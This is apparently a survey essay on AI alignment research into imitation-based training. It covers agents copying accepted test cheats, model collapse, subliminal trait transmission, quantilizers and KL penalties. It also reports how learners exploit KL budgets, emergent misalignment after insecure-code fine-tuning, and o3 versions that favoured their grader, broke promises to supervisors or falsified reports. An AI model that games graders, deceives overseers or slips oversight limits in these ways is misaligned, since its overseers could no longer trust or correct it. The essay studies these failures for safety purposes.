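Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. An early warning from an honest agent helped a lot. After a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet labelled, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the system had already accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

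This resembles HCH less than it seems to. In a strict tree, a copy sees the question it receives and the answers to its own sub-questions, but not the work of copies elsewhere. Vaid's results suggest that this isolation is good protection. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70 per cent of the time within the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. But *The Decomposition Tax* found that isolation reduces accuracy, so developers would be under pressure to relax it.

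Vaid's agents were also commercial models with plenty of training beyond imitation. Whether cheating spread depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the result is a reason to worry about imitative amplification, but it doesn't refute it. A faithful copy of a person might still cheat, since people also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it.

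The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the cheating spread only through what agents read. In imitative amplification, Amp(M)'s answers become training data for the next M, so one accepted cheat could influence every copy in later rounds. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats produces lasting misbehaviour, and an experiment testing this would matter more for amplification than the one with fixed weights.

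### Repeated training on model output

There is more evidence about models that learn from other models round after round. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They used the fine-tuned model to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real text. Later models trained with none of the original data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation kept a random tenth of the original data, the damage was minor.

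Shumailov and colleagues call the effect *model collapse*. Rare answers disappear first. If people give some answer once in 1,000 times and a model learns from 1,000 sampled answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample doesn't include it. In the simplest version of the theory, a model never gives an answer that is missing from its sample, so no later model gives it either, and after enough generations only one answer remains. The researchers generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the experiment may have exaggerated the loss.

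Losing rare behaviour can help or harm safety. A person's one-in-a-million destructive impulse would disappear early, but so would a careful person's rare decisions to stop work because something seems wrong. Those decisions are a large part of the reason to imitate careful people.

Collapse is avoidable. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) in rounds on short children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose in every case when each round's synthetic stories replaced the old data, but the error stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and all the synthetic ones.

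They also proved a version of this for linear models. With replacement, each round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the existing data dilutes the new noise, so the contribution of round i shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds there are. With equally large datasets of purely synthetic text, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly. Image models were a partial exception in the experiments, since their error still rose slowly with accumulation and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites further work in which adding new real data in each round also prevented collapse.

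In some ways imitative amplification is safer than these experiments. M imitates a person working with the previous M, rather than the previous M itself, and she can reject its answers. A model that always gives the most likely answer will also leave out her random mistakes, though it will learn her consistent ones as faithfully as everything else.

Human labour is expensive, so developers will want to replace most of it. Christiano and colleagues used a learned predictor of the person to generate their training data, and Hubinger suggests that the model M could stand in for the person more often when it is confident. A model with a systematic error is often confident, so a person would be least likely to see its worst mistakes.

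Old human data are also less useful here than they were for Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose original stories covered the same material as the test stories. In amplification, later rounds involve questions that no unaided person has answered, so the only human data on them come from people who consulted the possibly mistaken M. Fresh human work will keep the model's style and common sense from decaying, but it's unclear how much it will help the model answer the hardest questions correctly. Faithful imitation also gets harder as Amp(M) improves. A model that can't follow a long argument may still learn to reproduce its tone and give a confident conclusion.

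### Traits that the training text does not show

The answers M learns from might pass on unwanted traits even if every answer looks fine. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's traits from text unrelated to those traits. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing outputs that were not well-formed lists of numbers, they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these sequences. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

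When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the ordinary student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers produced by a teacher with a favourite from those produced by an ordinary teacher, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50. The trait also passed through sequences of chess moves, though more weakly. But transmission was inconsistent. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and a third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

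Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a reason to worry less about subliminal learning. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. In the open models they studied, subliminal learning was strongest when the addition was moderately sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 13 per cent with no system prompt, which was close to its ordinary rate. However, Cloud and colleagues found their most reliable effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to those models.

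Imitative amplification has some of the features that favour transmission. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, and that it can cross between different models when the training questions are broad. Here the teacher is a person using M, the student is the next version of M, and the questions are as broad as developers can make them. But the person writes or at least chooses the final answer, and nobody has published a test of whether that prevents transmission. A person who rewrites each answer in her own words probably removes much more of the signal than one who approves the model's draft.

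Training on rewards instead of direct imitation may not stop hidden traits from spreading. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge can pass a hidden trait to a student through its scores alone, even when the student trains only on its own text. The transfer was not detectable when the judge was built on a different model, so developers could alternate between unrelated base models from round to round, though this would be expensive. Other defences are less complete. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing subliminal learning require developers to know which trait they are looking for, and a hidden trait is dangerous largely because developers don't know what it is.

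### A model that influences its own targets

The third assumption would fail more seriously if M pursued a goal of its own and imitated well only to protect that goal. Cohen and Hutter consider this kind of deceptive alignment unlikely in an imitator. Their argument is weaker for a model that trains on the effects of its own outputs, as M does in every round, because M's answers shape what the person says and what she says becomes M's next target.

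In a mild failure that Hubinger describes, a model that cared about the consequences of its answers might make them simpler and less useful, because the person consulting it would then be easier to predict. He wants M to be *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without regard to later effects. Testers could look for this steering by training two copies on the same questions but never training one of them on answers that its own output had influenced. If myopia failed, only the copy that did train on such answers would drift towards simpler, less useful answers to the person's sub-questions.

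His main safeguard is to have Amp(M) inspect M's internal workings with interpretability tools whenever the target changes. The inspector is a person with the previous model's help, so she is at least as capable as any target M has trained on. But M could become more capable than its targets by finding more efficient ways to do the same thing, and deception may be easier to hide than to detect. If the inspections missed deceptive models that researchers had planted, the proposal would lose this safeguard, and its safety would depend on such models not arising.

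### Fatal and costly results

The most damaging result would be errors that copies share and that become more common with each round, even though new people take part every time. Testers would need questions whose answers they can check but the participants can't, such as mathematical problems with machine-checked solutions. In each round they would count how often three copies agree on the same wrong answer. If the rate started at 0.1 per cent and tripled every round, it would reach 73 per cent after six more rounds. Voting doesn't remove shared errors, and if new human data didn't either, only an outside check on the answers could correct them. A proposal that had such a check for every important question would no longer need HCH.

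Hidden traits would be fatal to imitative amplification if they survived imitation that looked faithful. To test this, researchers could give the first model a harmless but unusual trait, run several rounds with real people writing the final answers, and compare the results with a control without the trait. The experiment should train all the weights and vary the prompts, because Nief and colleagues found that the effect can vanish under those conditions. Developers could learn very little about what M had become by checking its answers if the last model still had the trait, readers couldn't find it in the training text, and changing the base model between rounds didn't remove it. A trait that halved in strength each round would be much less serious, since developers could start from a well-tested model and let any remaining traits fade over later rounds.

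Most of the failures found so far only increase the computation or human work the proposal needs. Three-way voting triples the number of calls, and giving every copy the source material increases both the amount of reading and the exposure to manipulation. Keeping the original human data takes almost no extra work, but keeping people involved on the hardest questions could take a great deal. At five minutes per answer, a tree of 1,093 answers requires 91 hours of human work for a single question. Developers could do that for only a small sample of questions, so the finished model's safety would depend mostly on how well they chose the sample.

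## Using a human imitator to limit a reinforcement learner

The proposals so far don't train with reinforcement learning, and they may produce systems too weak to compete. A compromise is to let a system seek reward while a human imitator limits how far it departs from what a person might do. Reward makes the system capable, and the imitator is supposed to rule out methods that developers can't list in advance but that no sensible person would use.

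An imitator used to limit a reinforcement learner has to be accurate about things people hardly ever do, and ordinary training barely tests those predictions. Suppose the imitator wrongly gives a probability of one in a million to disabling a safety alarm. An imitator acting alone will almost never disable it, but if doing so earns reward, a reinforcement learner can learn to disable it routinely.

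### Choosing from the best of what a person might do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions the imitator might take by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the imitator's relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it discards the lowest-ranked 90% of the imitator's probability and multiplies the rest by ten. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so expected harm is at most ten times the imitator's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that cap harm in this way.

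The cap gets looser as the system gets more selective. If an imitated trader loses clients £20 a day on average through reckless trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could lose them as much as £20,000 a day, but only if all the reckless trades were in the top thousandth by expected reward. A flawed measure of reward may well put them there, since trades that hide their risks look profitable.

The quantilizer's extra ability also comes from its selectivity. If the imitator would write a brilliant research plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 writes one at most once in a thousand. To get a brilliant plan nearly every time, developers would need q to be about one in a million, which could increase harm a millionfold. The proposal works best with an imitator whose harmful acts are much rarer than its brilliant ones. It also gains little if the imitator is nearly certain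 what the person will do, because the top thousandth then contains much the same action as the rest.

The cap applies to a single choice. A quantilizer that used q = 0.001 separately at each of ten steps could make some sequence of ten actions 10³⁰ times as likely as the human imitator would, which is effectively no limit. To keep the cap, it has to choose among whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for worlds with a finite number of states. This is encouraging, but an AI engineer would work in a much more open-ended world.

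Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization's guarantee holds. Carey splits what designers want into a stated reward and an unstated part, and assumes that the demonstrations do acceptably on the unstated part on average. If the stated reward can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If errors of any size can occur in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. A demonstrator's very harmful actions might be offset on average by very good ones, and a quantilizer might keep only the harmful ones.

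He also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately bad rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, another learner learned to trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners at the real task in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in it.

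Carey's quantilizers cloned the best-scoring human recordings. The top hundredth of his 380 pinball games is about four games, so a shortage of data may partly explain his results. The results weaken the case that quantilizing adds much ability, but the experiments were too small to provide much evidence about large language models.

Developers already use a similar method called best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the one it scores highest. Like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is under the model alone. Quality can still fall despite this cap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises at first and then falls as selection for a flawed score gets stronger.

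### Charging for departures from the imitator

The more common method in practice is a KL penalty. The learner's score is its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the imitator, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert derives the behaviour that maximises this score. The learner's probability for each answer is the imitator's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

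Suppose that ordinary answers earn 0, and that one way of cheating earns 1 and has a probability of one in a million under the imitator. With β = 0.05, e^(1/β) is about 485 million, and the ideal learner cheats 99.8 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, and the learner cheats about 2 per cent of the time. Developers therefore need a fairly good idea of the probability the imitator gives the worst acts when they choose β. No value of β stops the cheat but permits an honest answer that is equally rare and earns the same reward, because the formula gives both the same probability.

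If the imitator gives an act a probability of one in a million, a learner that makes the act certain diverges from the imitator by the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8 nats. Over an episode of 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.0014 nats per token. A slightly different writing style, at 0.01 nats per token, would add up to 100 nats over the same episode. A limit loose enough to allow the change in style would therefore also allow the act.

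A limit on KL divergence is so permissive because it restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio between the learner's and the imitator's probabilities, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* treats the two measures as members of one family. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 departs from the imitator by at most 2.3 nats, and one with q = 0.001 by at most 6.9. A KL limit of the same number of nats restricts a learner much less.

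| Limit on the learner | Highest probability of an act to which the imitator gives one in a million |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.001% |
| KL limit of 2.3 nats | 20% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 0.1% |
| KL limit of 6.9 nats | 55% |
| KL limit of 13.8 nats | 100% |

KL penalties have nevertheless helped in practice. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained against an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was designed to score unfamiliar answers conservatively, which suggests that a better reward can partly replace the imitator.

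*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on programming problems whose grader it could exploit. Although the model never cheated before this training, it came to cheat in up to 49.8 per cent of its answers when there was no KL penalty. A heavier penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of where it had started, so most of the benefit of reinforcement learning was lost too. If larger models behave the same way, developers will have to choose between preventing cheating and getting much benefit from the training.

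Many developers have dropped the penalty, which was standard practice when Cohen and colleagues wrote about it in 2024. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out, and Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit it. His team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward of an agent that works in a computer terminal, so they set it to zero.

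Lambert argues that this is less risky than it sounds. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and reinforcement learning tends to keep the model near its starting point even without a penalty, because it trains on the model's own samples. He cites research which found that this training favours the solutions to a new task that stay closest to the original model.

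Sampling limits what the model can learn, because training can only strengthen an act that the model has tried, and a one-in-a-million act may never come up. This protection is weaker if the model can reach the act through a series of more common ones, each earning slightly more reward than the last. As the table shows, the average divergence can also be small even when rare acts have become more common.

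A participant in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspected that the penalty mostly keeps sentences sounding natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could then write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to cheating. This is consistent with how the penalty is calculated, because a learner can commit to a bad plan in a few words, and an imitator that predicts each word from the text so far will then give high probability to words that carry out the plan.

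### Why the imitator can't rule out inhuman acts

A perfect imitator would assign zero probability to any act its demonstrator would never commit, so a reinforcement learner limited to a finite KL divergence from that imitator could never commit the act either. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this guarantee does not hold for learned imitators, even very good ones.

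Penalizing a learner's KL divergence from an imitator may not keep the learner close to the human demonstrator, partly because KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button, while the imitator and the learner each press it with probability 0.0001. Imitation training reduces the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator, which here is only 0.0001 nats. The penalty reduces the learner's divergence from the imitator, which here is zero. Neither limits the learner's divergence from the demonstrator, which is the one that matters for safety. That divergence is infinite here because the learner sometimes presses a button that the demonstrator never presses.

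The main theorem concerns an ideal *Bayesian imitator*. It considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit of length, and updates the weights as it sees more of the demonstrator's actions. Any such hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as the first day of 2040, and predicts reward-maximising actions from then on. No amount of past data can favour one over the other, because their predictions about everything so far are identical. The twin's starting weight is lower only by a fixed factor, due to the extra length needed to describe the event, the reward, a search for the best actions and one further technical quantity.

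If the extra description takes 100 bits, the imitator assigns the twins a combined probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Once the event occurs, a learner can switch to reward-seeking for the rest of its life for a total penalty of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats. Most of the penalty comes at the start, because as the learner behaves more like a twin, the imitator assigns such behaviour a higher probability and the penalty for it falls. The bound doesn't depend on how long the learner runs or how safe the demonstrator was.

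More data helps very little. As simple events occur in the data, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its shortest description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

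The theorem is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's view that a pure imitator is probably safe. If the imitator acts alone, a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of turning into a ruthless planner isn't dangerous. It becomes dangerous only when a second system has an incentive to search for that strategy and manages to find it. The theorem shows that the strategy would incur only a small penalty, but not that ordinary training would discover it. Unlike the ideal imitator, neural networks may also rule out some simple hypotheses entirely.

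Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, limits how much probability the learner can move from some actions to others. With a limit of 0.01, the learner could take any action 1 per cent of the time, even one to which the imitator gave no probability. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, only actions that maximise reward become more likely.

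They then looked for the effect in a real language model. Mixtral, a model from 2023, played both teacher and student in a written conversation, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, as rated by an automatic sentiment classifier. A purpose-built network kept the teacher within a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing, and the student then wrote nothing either, which earned a neutral 0.5 out of 1 each time. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns. Staying silent after that used almost none, because the imitator by then assigned a high probability to further silence.

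With 10 nats the teacher was silent less consistently, but it still used nearly all its budget trying to be. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the teacher's average departure per token was smaller.

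The imitator would follow a strategy that diverges from it by 10 nats about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a student's apologies with repeated silence, so they conclude that the imitator is more likely to do this than people are. But Mixtral imitates documents rather than teachers, and the internet contains plenty of broken transcripts and repeated blank lines. It may be predicting those documents quite accurately when it predicts more silence after a run of empty turns. If so, the experiment shows the danger of imitating the wrong population, and developers could partly fix that with cleaner data.

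The experiment also leaves a step of the theory untested, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem relies on reward-maximising strategies being simple in general, but silence would be simple whether or not it maximised reward. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a current model. Doing so would take few resources and would show whether the penalty for this sort of behaviour is larger with better imitators.

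One reader of Cohen and colleagues argued that people can judge results well beyond the range of their own behaviour. Someone might reward a system for curing malaria using steps they would never have thought of, so a strict limit based on imitation would rule out much of what makes the system useful. Another reader compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single words to a summary of the whole conversation. The summary "the teacher ignored the student" would have exposed the strategy, but a plan with an innocent-sounding summary would be harder to catch.

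### Asking a person when the models disagree

An imitator can also ask the person when it is uncertain what they would do. Cohen and colleagues describe such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. It asks the person with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives the only two possible actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

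As long as the set of plausible models includes the true demonstrator, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than she is. It gives zero probability to any action she would never take, even if every other model in the set assigns that action a high probability. Her answers also remove wrong models from the set, so requests for her help become rarer.

The toy example in the paper is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. That is 1.5 per cent of all steps, but about 4 per cent of the steps that required a decision, since on most steps no client needs a restaurant.

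The guarantee is far weaker than this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking the demonstrator is finite, so the probability must tend towards zero. With the toy example's settings, that sum can be as large as 2 × 10⁵⁰, which places no useful limit on requests in any real run. The theorem that unlikely events stay unlikely is similarly loose. In the toy example, its bound places no useful limit on the probability of a harmful event unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is extremely small. The method is strongest at preventing acts the demonstrator would never commit.

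In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues suggest using this cautious imitator to limit a reinforcement learner. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a learner that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The learner can't exploit the imitator's ignorance, because the imitator queries the demonstrator when it is uncertain.

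This is a good answer to the theorem, but nobody knows how to build it. The set of plausible models has to include the true demonstrator, so imitating a human would require a complete model of a person. A practical version might train several imitators and compare their predictions, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover all the important possibilities. They also expect the limit to make the system less capable, and describe their goal as decent superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance.

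The person also has to know what she would do. A travel agent knows which restaurant she would choose, but an engineer may not know what she would do on the 300th step of a plan that no human could have devised. She would then be guessing, and the cautious imitator would learn to copy her guesses.

### What further training does to an imitator

All these designs assume that developers keep a trustworthy copy of the imitator to compare the learner against. The learner usually starts as a copy of the same model, and experiments since 2025 show that further training can quickly change such a copy.

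In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant that answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. It almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security.

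A popular explanation is that a language model has learned to write as many different characters, and fine-tuning changes how likely it is to write as each one. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that an assistant is malicious, and malicious assistants hide flaws in their code 50 times as often as others do. One example of a hidden flaw raises the odds of malice to about 50 to 1,000. A second raises them to about 2,500 to 1,000, so the assistant is now more likely to be malicious than not. Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate odds, but this would explain why the class on security made such a difference, since nobody has to be malicious to write insecure code for a class. OpenAI researchers reported later in 2025 that they had found internal activity corresponding to a toxic character that largely controlled the effect. A few hundred harmless examples were enough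 to restore good behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the original model matters. Its internal activity on a test question partly predicted how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer to that question would be. None of the different training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved.

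If the character explanation is right, it weakens the case for KL penalties. Adopting a character to which the imitator assigns a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 6.9 nats to the penalty. After that, the imitator can predict the character's behavior from the earlier text, so staying in character adds little, just as continued silence did. This danger doesn't depend on unprecedented events or ideal Bayesian reasoning, because the malicious character was already in the human text. Developers could increase the penalty for adopting such a character by imitating a small group of trusted people instead of the whole internet, but they would then have much less data.

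Reinforcement learning can produce examples similar to hidden flaws by rewarding a model for cheating, even though nobody following the proposal would deliberately train on such flaws. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which including cheating in about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning demonstrations was enough to prime a model to cheat in later reinforcement learning. An imitator of ordinary programmers will have seen some who cheat on tests, so it may already have enough of a tendency to cheat for reward to strengthen.

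The most direct evidence about what reinforcement learning teaches comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one training run, before any safety training. The aim was to find out whether the model was trying to do what people intended or what its grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward. The two usually coincide, so behaviour alone can't show which one the model is pursuing.

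The researchers therefore gave copies of the model opposite false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the code matched the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model was favoring the grader. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

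The increase was large on some tests and uncertain on others. It was clearest in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool and then found it needed that tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
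| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late version broke its promise before the researchers gave it either belief. So the belief that honesty would earn reward changed its behaviour, and the false documents didn't teach it to lie. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The method has some support from tests on models trained to please a known party. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the measurement identified the right one on all four tests. It was less accurate for a model trained to please users, which appeared to slightly favor the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model. They also checked whether later versions of o3 absorbed or recalled the documents better, and concluded that this didn't explain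 the trend.

These results weaken any plan that relies on a model staying humanlike because it started that way. They don't refute using an imitator as a limit, because that would require comparing runs with penalties of different strengths. The earliest version had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show how much the purely predictive model sided with graders. People also study for the test, so a faithful imitator of ambitious students might score well above zero on this measure. A useful experiment would test the base model, a group of people, and several later versions trained with and without a limit, all on the same tasks.

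### Finding the price of a harmful act

For KL limits, the most useful measurement would be how many nats of divergence from the imitator a learner needs to cause harm. Researchers could reward a reinforcement learner for a specific harmful act in a sealed test environment, limit its KL divergence from the imitator, and raise the limit until it succeeded. They would then find the limit that another learner needs to make the improvement they actually want. If useful improvements take 20 nats and every harmful act takes at least 200, there is a wide range of safe limits. If harm takes fewer nats than useful improvement in most new situations, no KL limit around that imitator can work, and the design needs a better imitator. The experiment with Qwen3-4B gives some reason to worry, but it covered only cheating on programming problems in a small model.

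An attacking learner is a better test than ordinary sampling, because random samples would rarely contain a one-in-a-million act, which can also take many different forms. The attacker finds those forms, and researchers can then calculate how much probability the imitator gives to each. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a more capable learner might find a harmful act with a smaller penalty. Researchers should also repeat the test with imitators trained on more and more data. Cohen and colleagues' theorem predicts that the penalty for harmful acts will hardly rise in situations that are new to the imitator. A steady rise would suggest that real networks avoid the problem.

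The design that asks for help depends on its imitators becoming uncertain when their predictions are unreliable. To test this, researchers could have several imitators predict what a group of people would do in situations that none of the imitators had trained on, such as operating a laboratory with unfamiliar equipment, and then compare the predictions with what the people actually do. It would be dangerous if every imitator confidently predicted the same wrong action, because the system would not ask for help. Imitators trained on the same text with the same kind of network are likely to share many of these errors. If agreement among the imitators did not help predict whether they were right, that would refute this practical version of the design, but not the ideal version in theory.

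Whether anyone could afford to run the system depends on how often it asks a human for help. Ten thousand copies that each make 1,000 decisions a day and ask for help with about 1 per cent of them would produce 100,000 questions a day. At two minutes per answer, that would take more than 400 people working full time. The rate has to fall well below 1 per cent in familiar work and rise quickly when conditions change. Testers should therefore change the conditions without warning and record how many wrong actions the system takes before it first asks a question.

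## Asking a predictor for research that people would have written

An imitator could also do useful work just by writing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes describing to a text predictor a situation in which capable people have produced good alignment research, and having it predict what they wrote. Alignment researchers would then read the predicted document and use whatever they find sound. The described situation can include more researchers or ten more years of work, so the document could be better than anything people have written so far. The document is supposed to be safe to read because its predicted authors are people.

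### Choosing the situation

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues treat the prompt as an observation someone might make, and the continuation as a prediction about a world where they make it. Observations are evidence about the past. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday. In the same way, the first page of an excellent paper implies that somebody had the idea and did the work. In the discussion under the online version, a co-author explains that this backward inference is only a way of thinking about the prediction, and that the network probably doesn't literally perform it.

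If the only question is whether the author is a person or an AI, the probability of a document D after a prompt C is

P(D | C) = P(human | C) × P(D | human, C) + P(AI | C) × P(D | AI, C).

The proposal needs the first term to account for nearly all of the total.

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) similarly describes language models as *simulators*. On this view, a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produce it, including writers' thinking. The simulated writers, called *simulacra*, can have any goals, because training rewards accurate prediction of a swindler's letter as much as of a judge's ruling. Developers therefore have to use the prompt to choose which writer the model simulates. Hubinger and colleagues add that a good predictor must also model the writer's surroundings, since these affect what people write.

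They gave a version of GPT-3.5 a very simple prompt, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The output opened with a statement of regret that no single solution exists, which is a reasonable prediction of what such an article would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model produced a introduction with a generic announcement of a full solution. Predicting a document that only claims to solve a problem is much easier than predicting one that contains the solution.

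A serious attempt would use a fuller prompt. It might give a journal's web address, a date in 2021, the names of four researchers, a summary of their three years of work and two reports in which referees call the proofs correct, then break off at the paper's first line. Each detail makes some other explanation of the text, such as an April Fools' joke, less likely. But a prompt can only contain what somebody would see, so it can't stipulate that the proofs are correct or that the four researchers wrote the paper.

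The proposal also suits proofs better than experiments. Readers can check a predicted proof directly. But nobody has run the experiments in a predicted paper, so its results are the model's guesses, and readers would have to run the experiments themselves to check them.

### When an AI is the likelier author

Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the model will predict that an AI probably wrote the document, and imitate that AI. When they had GPT-3.5 write a short article about the future of AI, the article ended with a statement that "an AI writer" had written it. They note that the model's later training may have made this statement more likely.

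A little evidence can be enough for the model to predict that an AI wrote a document. Suppose AI systems write half of all comparable documents, and some feature of the prompt is four times as likely in AI text as in human text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an AI author rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so a good predictor should give that a probability of 80 per cent.

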